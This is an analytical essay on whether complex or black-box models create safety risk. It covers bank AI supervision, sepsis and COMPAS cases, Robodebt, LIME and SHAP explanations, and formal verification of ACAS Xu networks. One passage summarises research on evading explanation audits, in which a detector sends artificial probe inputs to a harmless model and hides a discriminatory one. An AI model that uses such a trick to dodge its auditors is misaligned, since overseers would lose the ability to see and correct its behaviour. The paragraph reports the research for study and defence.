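SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents, but examiners were already asking about them. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that the Federal Reserve and the OCC were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, and were judging it under existing frameworks. On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", the government's new term. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and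 Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements but includes the ability to explain or trace an output among the factors examiners may consider. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the test is whether a bank can trace an output to reasons good enough to meet its legal duties, such as notifying refused applicants of the reasons. Real-time credit decisions fall in the highest of the framework's four risk tiers.

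In SR 26-2, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and the bank weighs that risk against the model's purpose and the size of the business that depends on it. The OCC framework, by contrast, lets examiners classify a system by its freedom to act, the degree of human oversight and the possible consequences of its failure, regardless of its technical sophistication. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

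## Whether complex models create operational safety risk

Supervisors can reasonably differ over how much complexity matters, because the argument that complexity is dangerous has several steps and some are weaker than others:

1. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for people to see its errors.
2. Errors that nobody can see may survive testing.
3. An organisation that automates its decisions applies those errors quickly and to many people.
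4. Complexity that the organisation doesn't need is therefore a hazard, even if the model tests well.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators don't expect and can't see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last so closely that nobody can stop a fault from spreading. A university is complex in this sense but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department seldom causes immediate harm in another. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts interact.

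Complexity in Perrow's sense depends on how parts interact, not on a model's size. Two valves interact if they cause a failure only when exactly one of them is open, because the effect of opening one depends on the other. A form that adds up a hundred answers has no such interactions, since no answer changes the effect of another. Coupling depends more on the organisation than on the model. The same loan model is loosely coupled if an officer reviews every refusal and tightly coupled if its output automatically triggers the refusal letter.

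### Interpretability as a safety measure

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) draws on older branches of engineering to define safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of serious harm. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, as when a hospital knows that its alarm misses a quarter of sepsis cases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the probabilities, perhaps because next year's patients will differ from those in the records. Training a model to make few errors on past records reduces the risk but not this uncertainty.

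Engineers can make a system safer in four ways. They can leave out the hazard (inherently safe design), as airship builders do by avoiding hydrogen. They can also add a margin, make the system fail harmlessly as a fuse does, or rely on procedures such as audits and training. Varshney classes interpretability as inherently safe design. A complex model may rely on a quirk of its training records that won't hold later, but someone who reads an interpretable model can find the quirk and remove it. He concedes that removing it may reduce accuracy on data that resemble the training records. Varshney and Alemzadeh add in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) that a post-hoc explanation doesn't qualify as inherently safe design, because it is not the rule that produces the predictions.

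The comparison with hydrogen seems too generous to interpretability. An airship without hydrogen is safe from a hydrogen fire whether or not anyone inspects it, but an interpretable model with a bad rule stays dangerous until somebody reads the rule and objects. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights corrected its absurd price less than people who couldn't. Interpretability is closer to a procedural safeguard that makes audits work better. Varshney's other proposal, to exclude inputs that don't cause the outcome, fits the comparison better, although a remaining input may carry the same information, as wheezing does for asthma.

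Margins and safe failure don't require a readable model. Suppose a hospital can't tell whether next year's patients will resemble last year's. Model A would get 5% of cases wrong if they do and 20% if they don't, and model B would get 7% and 9% wrong. The best possible models for the two situations would get 5% and 8% wrong. Model A could therefore do up to 12 percentage points worse than the best model, and B up to 2 points worse. A cautious hospital would choose B, even though A does better on last year's records, and it could do so without reading either model.

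A model can also fail safely by declining to predict and passing the case to a person. Developers usually have it decline when a prediction is close to the threshold. Varshney warns that this rule is wrong for unusual cases, because with few or no training records, even a confident prediction reflects little beyond the model's built-in assumptions. He would send every rare combination of inputs to a person. Human review takes time, and a system that works in milliseconds cannot wait for one. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that such a system can only stop in some reasonable way.

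### Changing one thing changes everything

In 2015 Sculley and colleagues at Google described the maintenance problems of machine learning as hidden technical debt, a software term for shortcuts that save time now and create more work later. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) restates their best-known principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each unit of either of two overlapping blood tests, and the laboratory then buys a less precise machine for the first test. Retraining the model shifts weight to the second test, although the second test has not changed.

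That example has two inputs and a simple sum, so entanglement doesn't require a complicated model. Adding inputs makes it worse, though, since 130 inputs form 8,385 pairs that might overlap.

Entanglement also occurs between programs. Suppose a sepsis score runs five points too high, and the hospital's bed planners notice and subtract five. When the developers correct the score, the planners' number will be five points too low. The developers may not know that the planners use the score. *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020), drawing on Sculley and colleagues, notes that the learning code is only a small part of a machine learning system and that small changes can spread through the rest unnoticed. A hospital that replaced its black-box model with a scorecard would still have the bed-planning problem.

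*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. Engineers can usually reproduce a defect in ordinary software, though it may be expensive to fix. An agent's outputs, by contrast, are probabilistic. The agent also writes to memory and acts in outside systems, so one odd output can alter later steps, sometimes without raising any alarm. This is much closer to Perrow's interactive complexity than a long questionnaire is.

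### Models that pass the same test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out records from the same source as the training data. It examines how those models perform on other data. In the pneumonia records, asthma was associated with survival, so any well-fitted model would learn the same mistake. An underspecified procedure is less predictable, because two runs of the same program may produce one model that works in a new hospital and one that doesn't, and the usual test on held-out records wouldn't reveal the difference.

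One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this rate can be estimated from the case counts. The numbers below are invented, but they follow from the model's equations.

| β | D | Early growth per day | Share of population infected at the peak |
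|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 48% |

All three versions fit the early weeks equally well. The computer may return a different one depending on the value of D where it starts searching.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants are near-duplicates, so analysts usually keep one from each cluster. The researchers built 1,000 models, each using a different selection of variants. All performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The models' rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135).

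Hidden errors can therefore survive ordinary testing even in simple models, but complexity makes them more likely. When a network has more adjustable weights than training records, the records can't determine all the weights. In a theoretical analysis of one simple kind of network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one trained network, could triple its error while barely affecting another that had tested equally well. They also retrained large networks for images, language and medical records, changing little more than the random seed, and found evidence of underspecification in every field.

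Reading the model helps in only some of these cases. An epidemiologist can compare D with the known infectious period and reject 20 days if the disease clears in a week. But a geneticist who reads the eye-pressure weights can't tell which variant in a cluster affects the eye and which variants merely accompany it.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which also work on black boxes. A tester can compare a model's results across groups of patients, run it on data from another place or machine, or change a detail that shouldn't affect the output and see whether it does. Each test finds only the kind of fault that someone thought to look for. Still, a hospital that ran all three tests on a black box would probably know more about its behaviour than one that read a scorecard and tested it only on last year's patients.

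### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model looks like an ideal example of a dangerous black box. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, and that hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers in Michigan then checked the model's scores on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one American health authorities use. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they measured an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged nearly one patient in five.

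Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to the outcome Epic had chosen for the model to predict. The company identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses. This would have reduced false alarms, but the model was already missing two thirds of the cases.

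*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied the point at which it stopped counting the model's scores.

| Scores counted until | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| The patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
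| The first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A model that uses such orders as inputs can score well by reflecting what staff already suspect, a problem researchers call label leakage. Before those orders, the sepsis model ranked patients no better than chance, though this may be partly because it had less data that early in a stay.

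The first model was only a weighted sum, so a complicated formula did not cause these problems. Its main faults were a badly chosen outcome and, as Wong and colleagues suggest, the use of antibiotics as an input. Secrecy made both harder to notice. A doctor who saw antibiotic orders on a published list of inputs might well have questioned what the alert added.

In 2022 Epic released a more complex replacement, made of boosted trees that each hospital can tune to its own patients. On the patients studied by Wong and colleagues, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the new one performed better at every site and every threshold. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trees, because Epic also corrected earlier faults in its method and added the local tuning. A published additive model with the same corrections might have done as well, but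 nobody has reported such a test. The new model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan fell into that gap.

More than 100 organisations were still using the first model in August 2025. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of that model, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65. AUCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The review also covered Epic's other tools, and Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies in it concerned first-generation models.

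The case supports the claim that automated errors spread widely. Epic's poor definition of sepsis went to hundreds of hospitals, whereas one doctor's would affect only her own patients. The case gives less support to the claim about speed, since clinicians still had to act on the alerts.

### Secrecy and length in the Rodriguez case

In 2016 a New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodriguez, who had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in the *New York Times* in 2017 that he had found a mistake in one of the answers on his form. He couldn't prove to the board how much the mistake mattered, because the company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from confirming that a correct score would have freed him, although Rudin attributes the refusal to the miscalculation.

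At the error rate Rudin assumes, three in four of the 137-answer COMPAS forms would contain at least one mistake, compared with one in twenty forms with five answers. But a mistake on a long form usually matters less. If every answer counted equally, one wrong answer would move the total by less than 1% of its range on the long form and by 20% on the short one. The short form's advantage is that a prisoner and an official can check all five answers together in a minute. Rudin points out that when mistakes go undetected, two identical prisoners can get different decisions by chance.

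Publishing the formula would have helped Rodriguez however long it was, because he or his lawyer could have corrected the answer and run the calculation again. A computer can do this as quickly with 137 answers as with five. If the formula had been a five-line card but kept secret, he would have had much the same difficulty until somebody reverse-engineered it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused far more harm with a formula that was easy to check. From 2015 the government looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving welfare payments. The payments depended on income in each fortnight, but tax office records generally gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by 26, treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, and presumed that the person owed a debt if they had reported less.

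Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

People who received the notices had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the automated scheme could start that many investigations in a week. In 2021 a Federal Court judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the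 scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Lawyers, tribunal members and welfare recipients pointed out the error, but the government kept averaging incomes until late 2019. A readable formula gives critics something specific to object to, but officials can still ignore them. Robodebt was dangerous because automation removed the officials who used to check each case and greatly increased the number of cases, as described in the third step of the argument.

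### What a simple model leaves out

Robodebt's formula was also too simple for its task. The law required the calculation to use what a person earned in each fortnight, but averaging discarded that information. A longer calculation that used payslips would have been slower and harder to summarise, but correct.

Other models can leave out a hazard in the same way. A scorecard without an interaction term would give the two-valve pump a 50% risk in every position. An engineer could read it in seconds, but couldn't use it to tell when the pump is about to fail. Aircraft collision avoidance is a more serious example, because the right manoeuvre depends on how height, speed and the other aircraft's response combine.

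Removing complexity from a model may also add it to the work of the people who use it. COMPAS, for example, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must do so themselves, and they may do it inconsistently or not at all. A fair comparison of models therefore covers the whole operation, including what staff must remember and correct.

Most of the argument holds if its conclusion is limited to complexity that brings no needed improvement in performance. Extra inputs and interactions create more places for errors, worsen entanglement and leave more of the model's behaviour undetermined by the data, so an organisation should not accept them without a benefit in return. A hospital should drop forty extra inputs if its sepsis alarm misses as many cases with them as without them. Engineers should keep an interaction term that helps predict when a pump will fail, but test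 it more thoroughly. In either case, the organisation must still determine whether a person should check each decision before it takes effect, and whether the law allows it to use the model for these decisions.

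## The case for keeping a black box: explanation, validation and proof

An organisation that can't find a good enough interpretable model has three ways to justify a black box. It can explain individual outputs after the model produces them, show by testing that the model works, or prove mathematically that the model never behaves in certain ways.

### LIME: a simple model of one neighbourhood

Defenders of post-hoc explanation point out that a bad model can score well on a test. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a black box to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but only 57% of pages from religious and atheist websites. An explanation of one prediction showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost entirely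 in the atheism posts.

Their method, LIME, imitates the black box near a single case. To explain the classification of one post, it makes thousands of copies with words deleted at random and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words, say six or ten, that minimises

Σ exp(−D²/σ²) × (black box's output − weighted sum)²

D is the distance between a copy and the original post, and copies with a smaller D count for more. σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The explanation consists of the words in the sum and their weights. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

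Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten students trusted the model. After the students saw which patches of each photograph had influenced the prediction, only three still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

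Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can't explain everything. If the black box behaves in a complicated way even for inputs close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will match it. And if a model classes sepia photographs as "retro", no single patch of the image explains the result.

### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents a different method, SHAP, based on Shapley values from game theory, which divide a group's winnings among its players. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs.

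Suppose a lender's model uses two facts and gives these risks of default, with a quarter of borrowers in each cell (the numbers are invented).

| | Uses little of their credit | Uses most of their credit |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 4% | 12% |
| Missed payment | 16% | 48% |

The average risk is 20%. An applicant with a missed payment who uses most of her credit has a risk of 48%, and SHAP divides the 28-point difference between those two factors. If the lender learns about the missed payment first, the average for borrowers like her rises from 20% to 32%, and her credit use then raises it to 48%. The missed payment gets 12 points and credit use gets 16. If the lender learns about credit use first, the average rises to 30% and then to 48%, so the missed payment gets 18 points and credit use gets 10. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives the missed payment 15 points and credit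 use 13.

For any number of inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out i. v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

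Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction into a sum of input shares that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and a change to the model that never reduces an input's effect must not reduce its share. LIME can violate these conditions with its usual settings.

An applicant could still misread the result. SHAP attributed only 15 points of her risk to the missed payment, but without the missed payment her risk would fall by 36 points, to 12%. The shares explain how her risk differs from the average borrower's, so they don't measure how much it would fall if she changed something.

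Forty inputs have more than a trillion possible groups, so programs usually estimate the shares. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general estimate relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the inputs are independent of one another, which they rarely are in practice. Suppose another model uses only missed payments, and gives a risk of 50% to borrowers who have missed one and 10% to those who haven't. Half of all borrowers have missed a payment, and the same half use most of their credit. The average risk is 30%, so a borrower who missed a payment is 20 points above it. If SHAP accounts for the link between the two inputs, it gives each of them 10 points, even though the model ignores credit use, because a borrower's credit use reveals whether they missed a payment. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, the missed payment gets all 20 points,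 but the program has to run the model on combinations of facts that no real borrower has. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), SHAP software usually treats the inputs as independent, because the averages needed to account for links between them are hard to estimate.

### Why explanations can be wrong or chosen to suit

Rudin objects that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and nobody knows which. LIME can report how well its weighted sum fits nearby copies, which helps, but a close fit doesn't mean that the two models use the same facts. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a formula that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a formula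 that uses race can imitate a score that doesn't. Rudin would call such results summaries of predictions, since they don't describe the calculation. She adds that engineers who attach an explanation to a faulty black box have two models to troubleshoot.

Different methods can also give different main reasons for the same decision. Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk for a missed payment and 15 for high credit use, and that 80% of borrowers have missed a payment but only 20% have high credit use. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with both problems gets 20 × (1 − 0.8) = 4 points for the missed payment and 15 × (1 − 0.2) = 12 for credit use, so SHAP ranks credit use first. LIME would roughly recover the weights, 20 and 15, and rank the missed payment first. Both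 calculations are correct. LIME estimates how the applicant's score would change if she were different, while SHAP compares her with other borrowers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that such conflicts are common in practice and that data scientists often settle them by personal preference.

A lender could take advantage of this. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues (2022) consider cases where the organisation explaining a decision and the person affected by it have different interests. They argue that no single explanation is the true one, so without tampering with any software, the organisation can choose the explanation that is hardest to contest. In the example above, a lender that expected complaints about missed payments could use SHAP and report credit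 use as the main reason.

An organisation willing to cheat can hide a model's discrimination from LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, so Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), trained a detector to tell these from real records. Their system sent real defendants' records to a model that discriminated by race and artificial cases to a harmless one. LIME and SHAP then mostly described the harmless model. An auditor who ran the system on real records and compared the results by race would still have found the discrimination. Researchers were still working on defences against this attack in 2025, as in *SHLIME*.

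### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations could still be worthwhile if they helped people make better decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 points with one. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but this did not reliably protect the clinicians from bad advice.

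Other results are more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found that factory inspectors and radiologists did better with heatmaps than with predictions alone. In these tasks, an expert could check the marked spot for a defect. A clinician who sees a highlighted area of lung has a harder job, because she also has to work out what the model inferred from it.

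### Testing in place of understanding

Doctors often use treatments that nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Evidence that these drugs helped patients justified their use. London would hold black-box models to the same standard and restrict them to tasks where careful tests have shown them to be reliable.

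A convincing mechanism can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats predicted sudden death. A randomised trial then found that more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether interpretability should be a goal. In her view, people usually want it for some further purpose, such as preventing discrimination, which they can often achieve more directly. A lender can check whether its model disadvantages women by comparing the model's decisions and errors for men and women, without understanding its formula. This works well for problems someone already suspects, but the developers of the pneumonia models had no reason to test whether asthma lowered the predicted risk until they saw in a readable model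 that it did.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, especially criticize explanations for individual patients. A heatmap may highlight the correct part of an X-ray, but a doctor can't tell whether the model detected a sign of disease there or something irrelevant, and she may assume that it relied on the same feature she would have. They recommend thorough testing at several sites instead, although they think explanations can help developers look for faults across many cases.

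The MASAI trial tested a neural network in this way in Swedish breast screening (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with the network, which marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists who used the network found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, and did 44% fewer readings. A hospital could reasonably rely on this result without knowing how the network works.

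The usual reply is that a trial covers only the conditions it sampled. The Swedish trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one country. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs change with the equipment, the patients and the way staff keep records, and its developer may retrain it. Epic's sepsis model, for example, did much worse in independent tests than in the company's own. Trials also provide little evidence about small groups, because a trial of 10,000 patients includes only about ten people from a group that makes up one in a thousand.

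Testing on past records is weaker still, because the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma improved its score on those records. A randomised trial that let the model decide whom to admit could have exposed the mistake, but only after asthmatic patients had been sent home and enough of them had died to reveal it.

### How ACAS X computes its decision table

Aviation can't wait for the equivalent of a clinical trial, and engineers can't crash enough aircraft to measure a rare fault, so they supplement testing with mathematical methods. The best-studied example is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots or drones of a possible mid-air collision. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that collision avoidance is difficult because sensors are imprecise and pilots respond in different ways.

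Engineers used to write the rules for such systems by hand. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, instead had a computer derive the rules from models of how the aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and how the other aircraft may behave. The designers also assign a cost to each undesirable event, with a very high cost for a collision and a low one for an unnecessary turn. The computer then works backwards from the collision, using

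cost of an action now = immediate cost + average cost of the best action one step later

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a turn carries a penalty of 1. If the chance of a collision is 5% on the present course and 1% after a turn, the expected penalty is 50 for staying on course and 1 + 10 = 11 for turning, so the system advises a turn. If the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.1, so the system gives no advice. A full calculation derives these chances from every later step.

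ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, stores the results in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a table with seven inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds, the time until the two are at the same height, and the previous advice. The table scores five actions (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side) for each of 120 million combinations of these inputs, and the system takes the action with the best score. The 600 million scores are too many to read, but engineers can inspect and debate the costs and probabilities that produced them.

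### Why engineers tried neural networks

The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers had shrunk it by a factor of 180, while older aircraft computers have room for about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues tried to compress the table with decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of cases. A neural network of 2.4 megabytes differed in only 2%. (The trees were far too large to read, so choosing them would not have made the system interpretable.)

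Running the network took 50 times as long as looking up the table, so the researchers replaced it with 45 smaller networks, each for a different combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft would be at the same height. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. After changes to the training, the networks' rate fell to 1.45. The final networks reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

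Simulation leaves gaps, however, because the networks accept any value between the grid points. A wrong turn in a narrow range of speeds and angles might never come up in 10 million encounters.

### What Reluplex proved

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues looked for a way to check every input in a given range at once. They used the simple structure of the networks' units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't. If someone fixes which units are on and which are off, the whole network becomes a weighted sum that standard methods can check. But each network has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off.

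Reluplex searches for an input that would break a stated requirement. For example, a network with two units might output max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the requirement might be that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Because x is never negative in this range, the second unit always outputs zero and the first always outputs x. The output could therefore exceed 1 only if x did, which the range rules out. This proves the requirement for infinitely many values of x without testing any of them.

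In a larger network, the program starts with values that may be inconsistent, such as a unit whose output doesn't match its input, and repairs them one at a time. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only after repairing that unit five times without success. Limits on the inputs also determine early whether many units are on or off, as they did in the small example. If the program finds a consistent set of values, that set includes an input that breaks the requirement. If it rules out every possibility, the requirement holds.

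Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements on an early prototype of the 45 networks. The table gives five of them.

| Requirement | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a set limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
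| Never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst action in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, broken by 35 |
| Never advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | No answer in time |
| After a weak left turn with a large gap in height, advise only the same turn or none | 1 | Broken |

The researchers later decided that the 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The fault was therefore in the requirement rather than the networks. The last failure was a real departure from the original table, and the developers planned to fix that failure by retraining.

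The 41 successful proofs in the second row took more than four and a half days of computing in total. Katz and colleagues show that the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They also warn that, because of rounding errors, their program's results are not strictly guaranteed. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but somebody still has to state the requirement to be proved. An engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching" with a few numbers, but can't write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian.

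### What a proved property leaves out

The requirement in the first row of the table covers cases where the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost directly ahead, and both aircraft are flying fast, so the proof doesn't apply at 1,900 feet. The proof also covers one piece of advice at one moment, but avoiding a collision takes a series of turns.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined the whole sequence. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight at a constant speed, which should make collisions easy to avoid. They rounded the networks' inputs to a finite set of values, so that the system behaved like a large table, and traced every possible collision backwards to see whether it could start from a safe distance. They usually found one that could in less than a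 minute, and the same collisions occurred in the original networks, without rounding. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the networks turned it back in.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, with the aircraft starting at different heights, and found a collision in fewer than one batch in ten. Their backward search found a collision in which the drone was flying at 964 feet per second, but in 150 million random encounters of this kind, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second.

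The same method proved, in 32 minutes and 3.7 million checks, that the rounded version is safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Rounding makes any black box with few inputs easier to verify, whatever its design, and Bak and Tran suggest that certified systems could use it if slightly worse performance is acceptable. But the proof assumes perfect sensors and a predictable opponent. It also concerns a research prototype, so neither the collisions nor the guarantee should be attributed to the ACAS X systems in service.

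### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed standards for machine learning on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA wrote them to match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI that assists people or works in partnership with them, but not more independent systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the standards to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA expects to amend rules including those on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes.

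In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA makes proposals that are not yet binding but show what it expects from developers. It asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain, the range of conditions its developer says it can handle. The developer has to define the requirements, check that the system meets them, test how it responds to disturbances, monitor it in use and keep track of every version. EASA also wants controls on how developers collect, select and label the training data. A mathematical proof could support part of this, but it wouldn't replace the tests, the monitoring or the checks on the data.

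### When each justification is enough

A post-hoc explanation is enough for a developer who is looking for faults and can check what it suggests. The husky explanation pointed to snow, and the developer could confirm this by photographing a husky in snow. A loan applicant needs more, because she can't run the model and has to accept the lender's account of why it refused her, produced by a method the lender chose. If the law entitles her to the actual reasons, the lender needs a model it can read them from, or at least an independent auditor with access to the model.

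Validation is enough when the organisation can measure the outcome that matters, the trial included the kinds of people and equipment the model will be used with, and someone keeps measuring after deployment. Breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions, since later check-ups reveal most missed cancers. Lending is harder, because the lender never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. A hospital that replaces its scanners or installs a new version of the model needs to test again, and it should check the results separately for any group too small to affect the overall result.

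Proof is enough only for the requirement proved, and only while its assumptions hold. It works best for systems with a few numerical inputs and a precise definition of failure. A developer could prove that a sepsis alarm never lowers its risk estimate when a patient's lactate rises, but no proof can show that the alarm catches sepsis, because that depends on the patients. A proof for a collision-avoidance system should cover the whole encounter, and engineers still need flight tests to check whether the sensors and pilots behave as the proof assumes.

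## What evidence must be kept to reconstruct an AI failure

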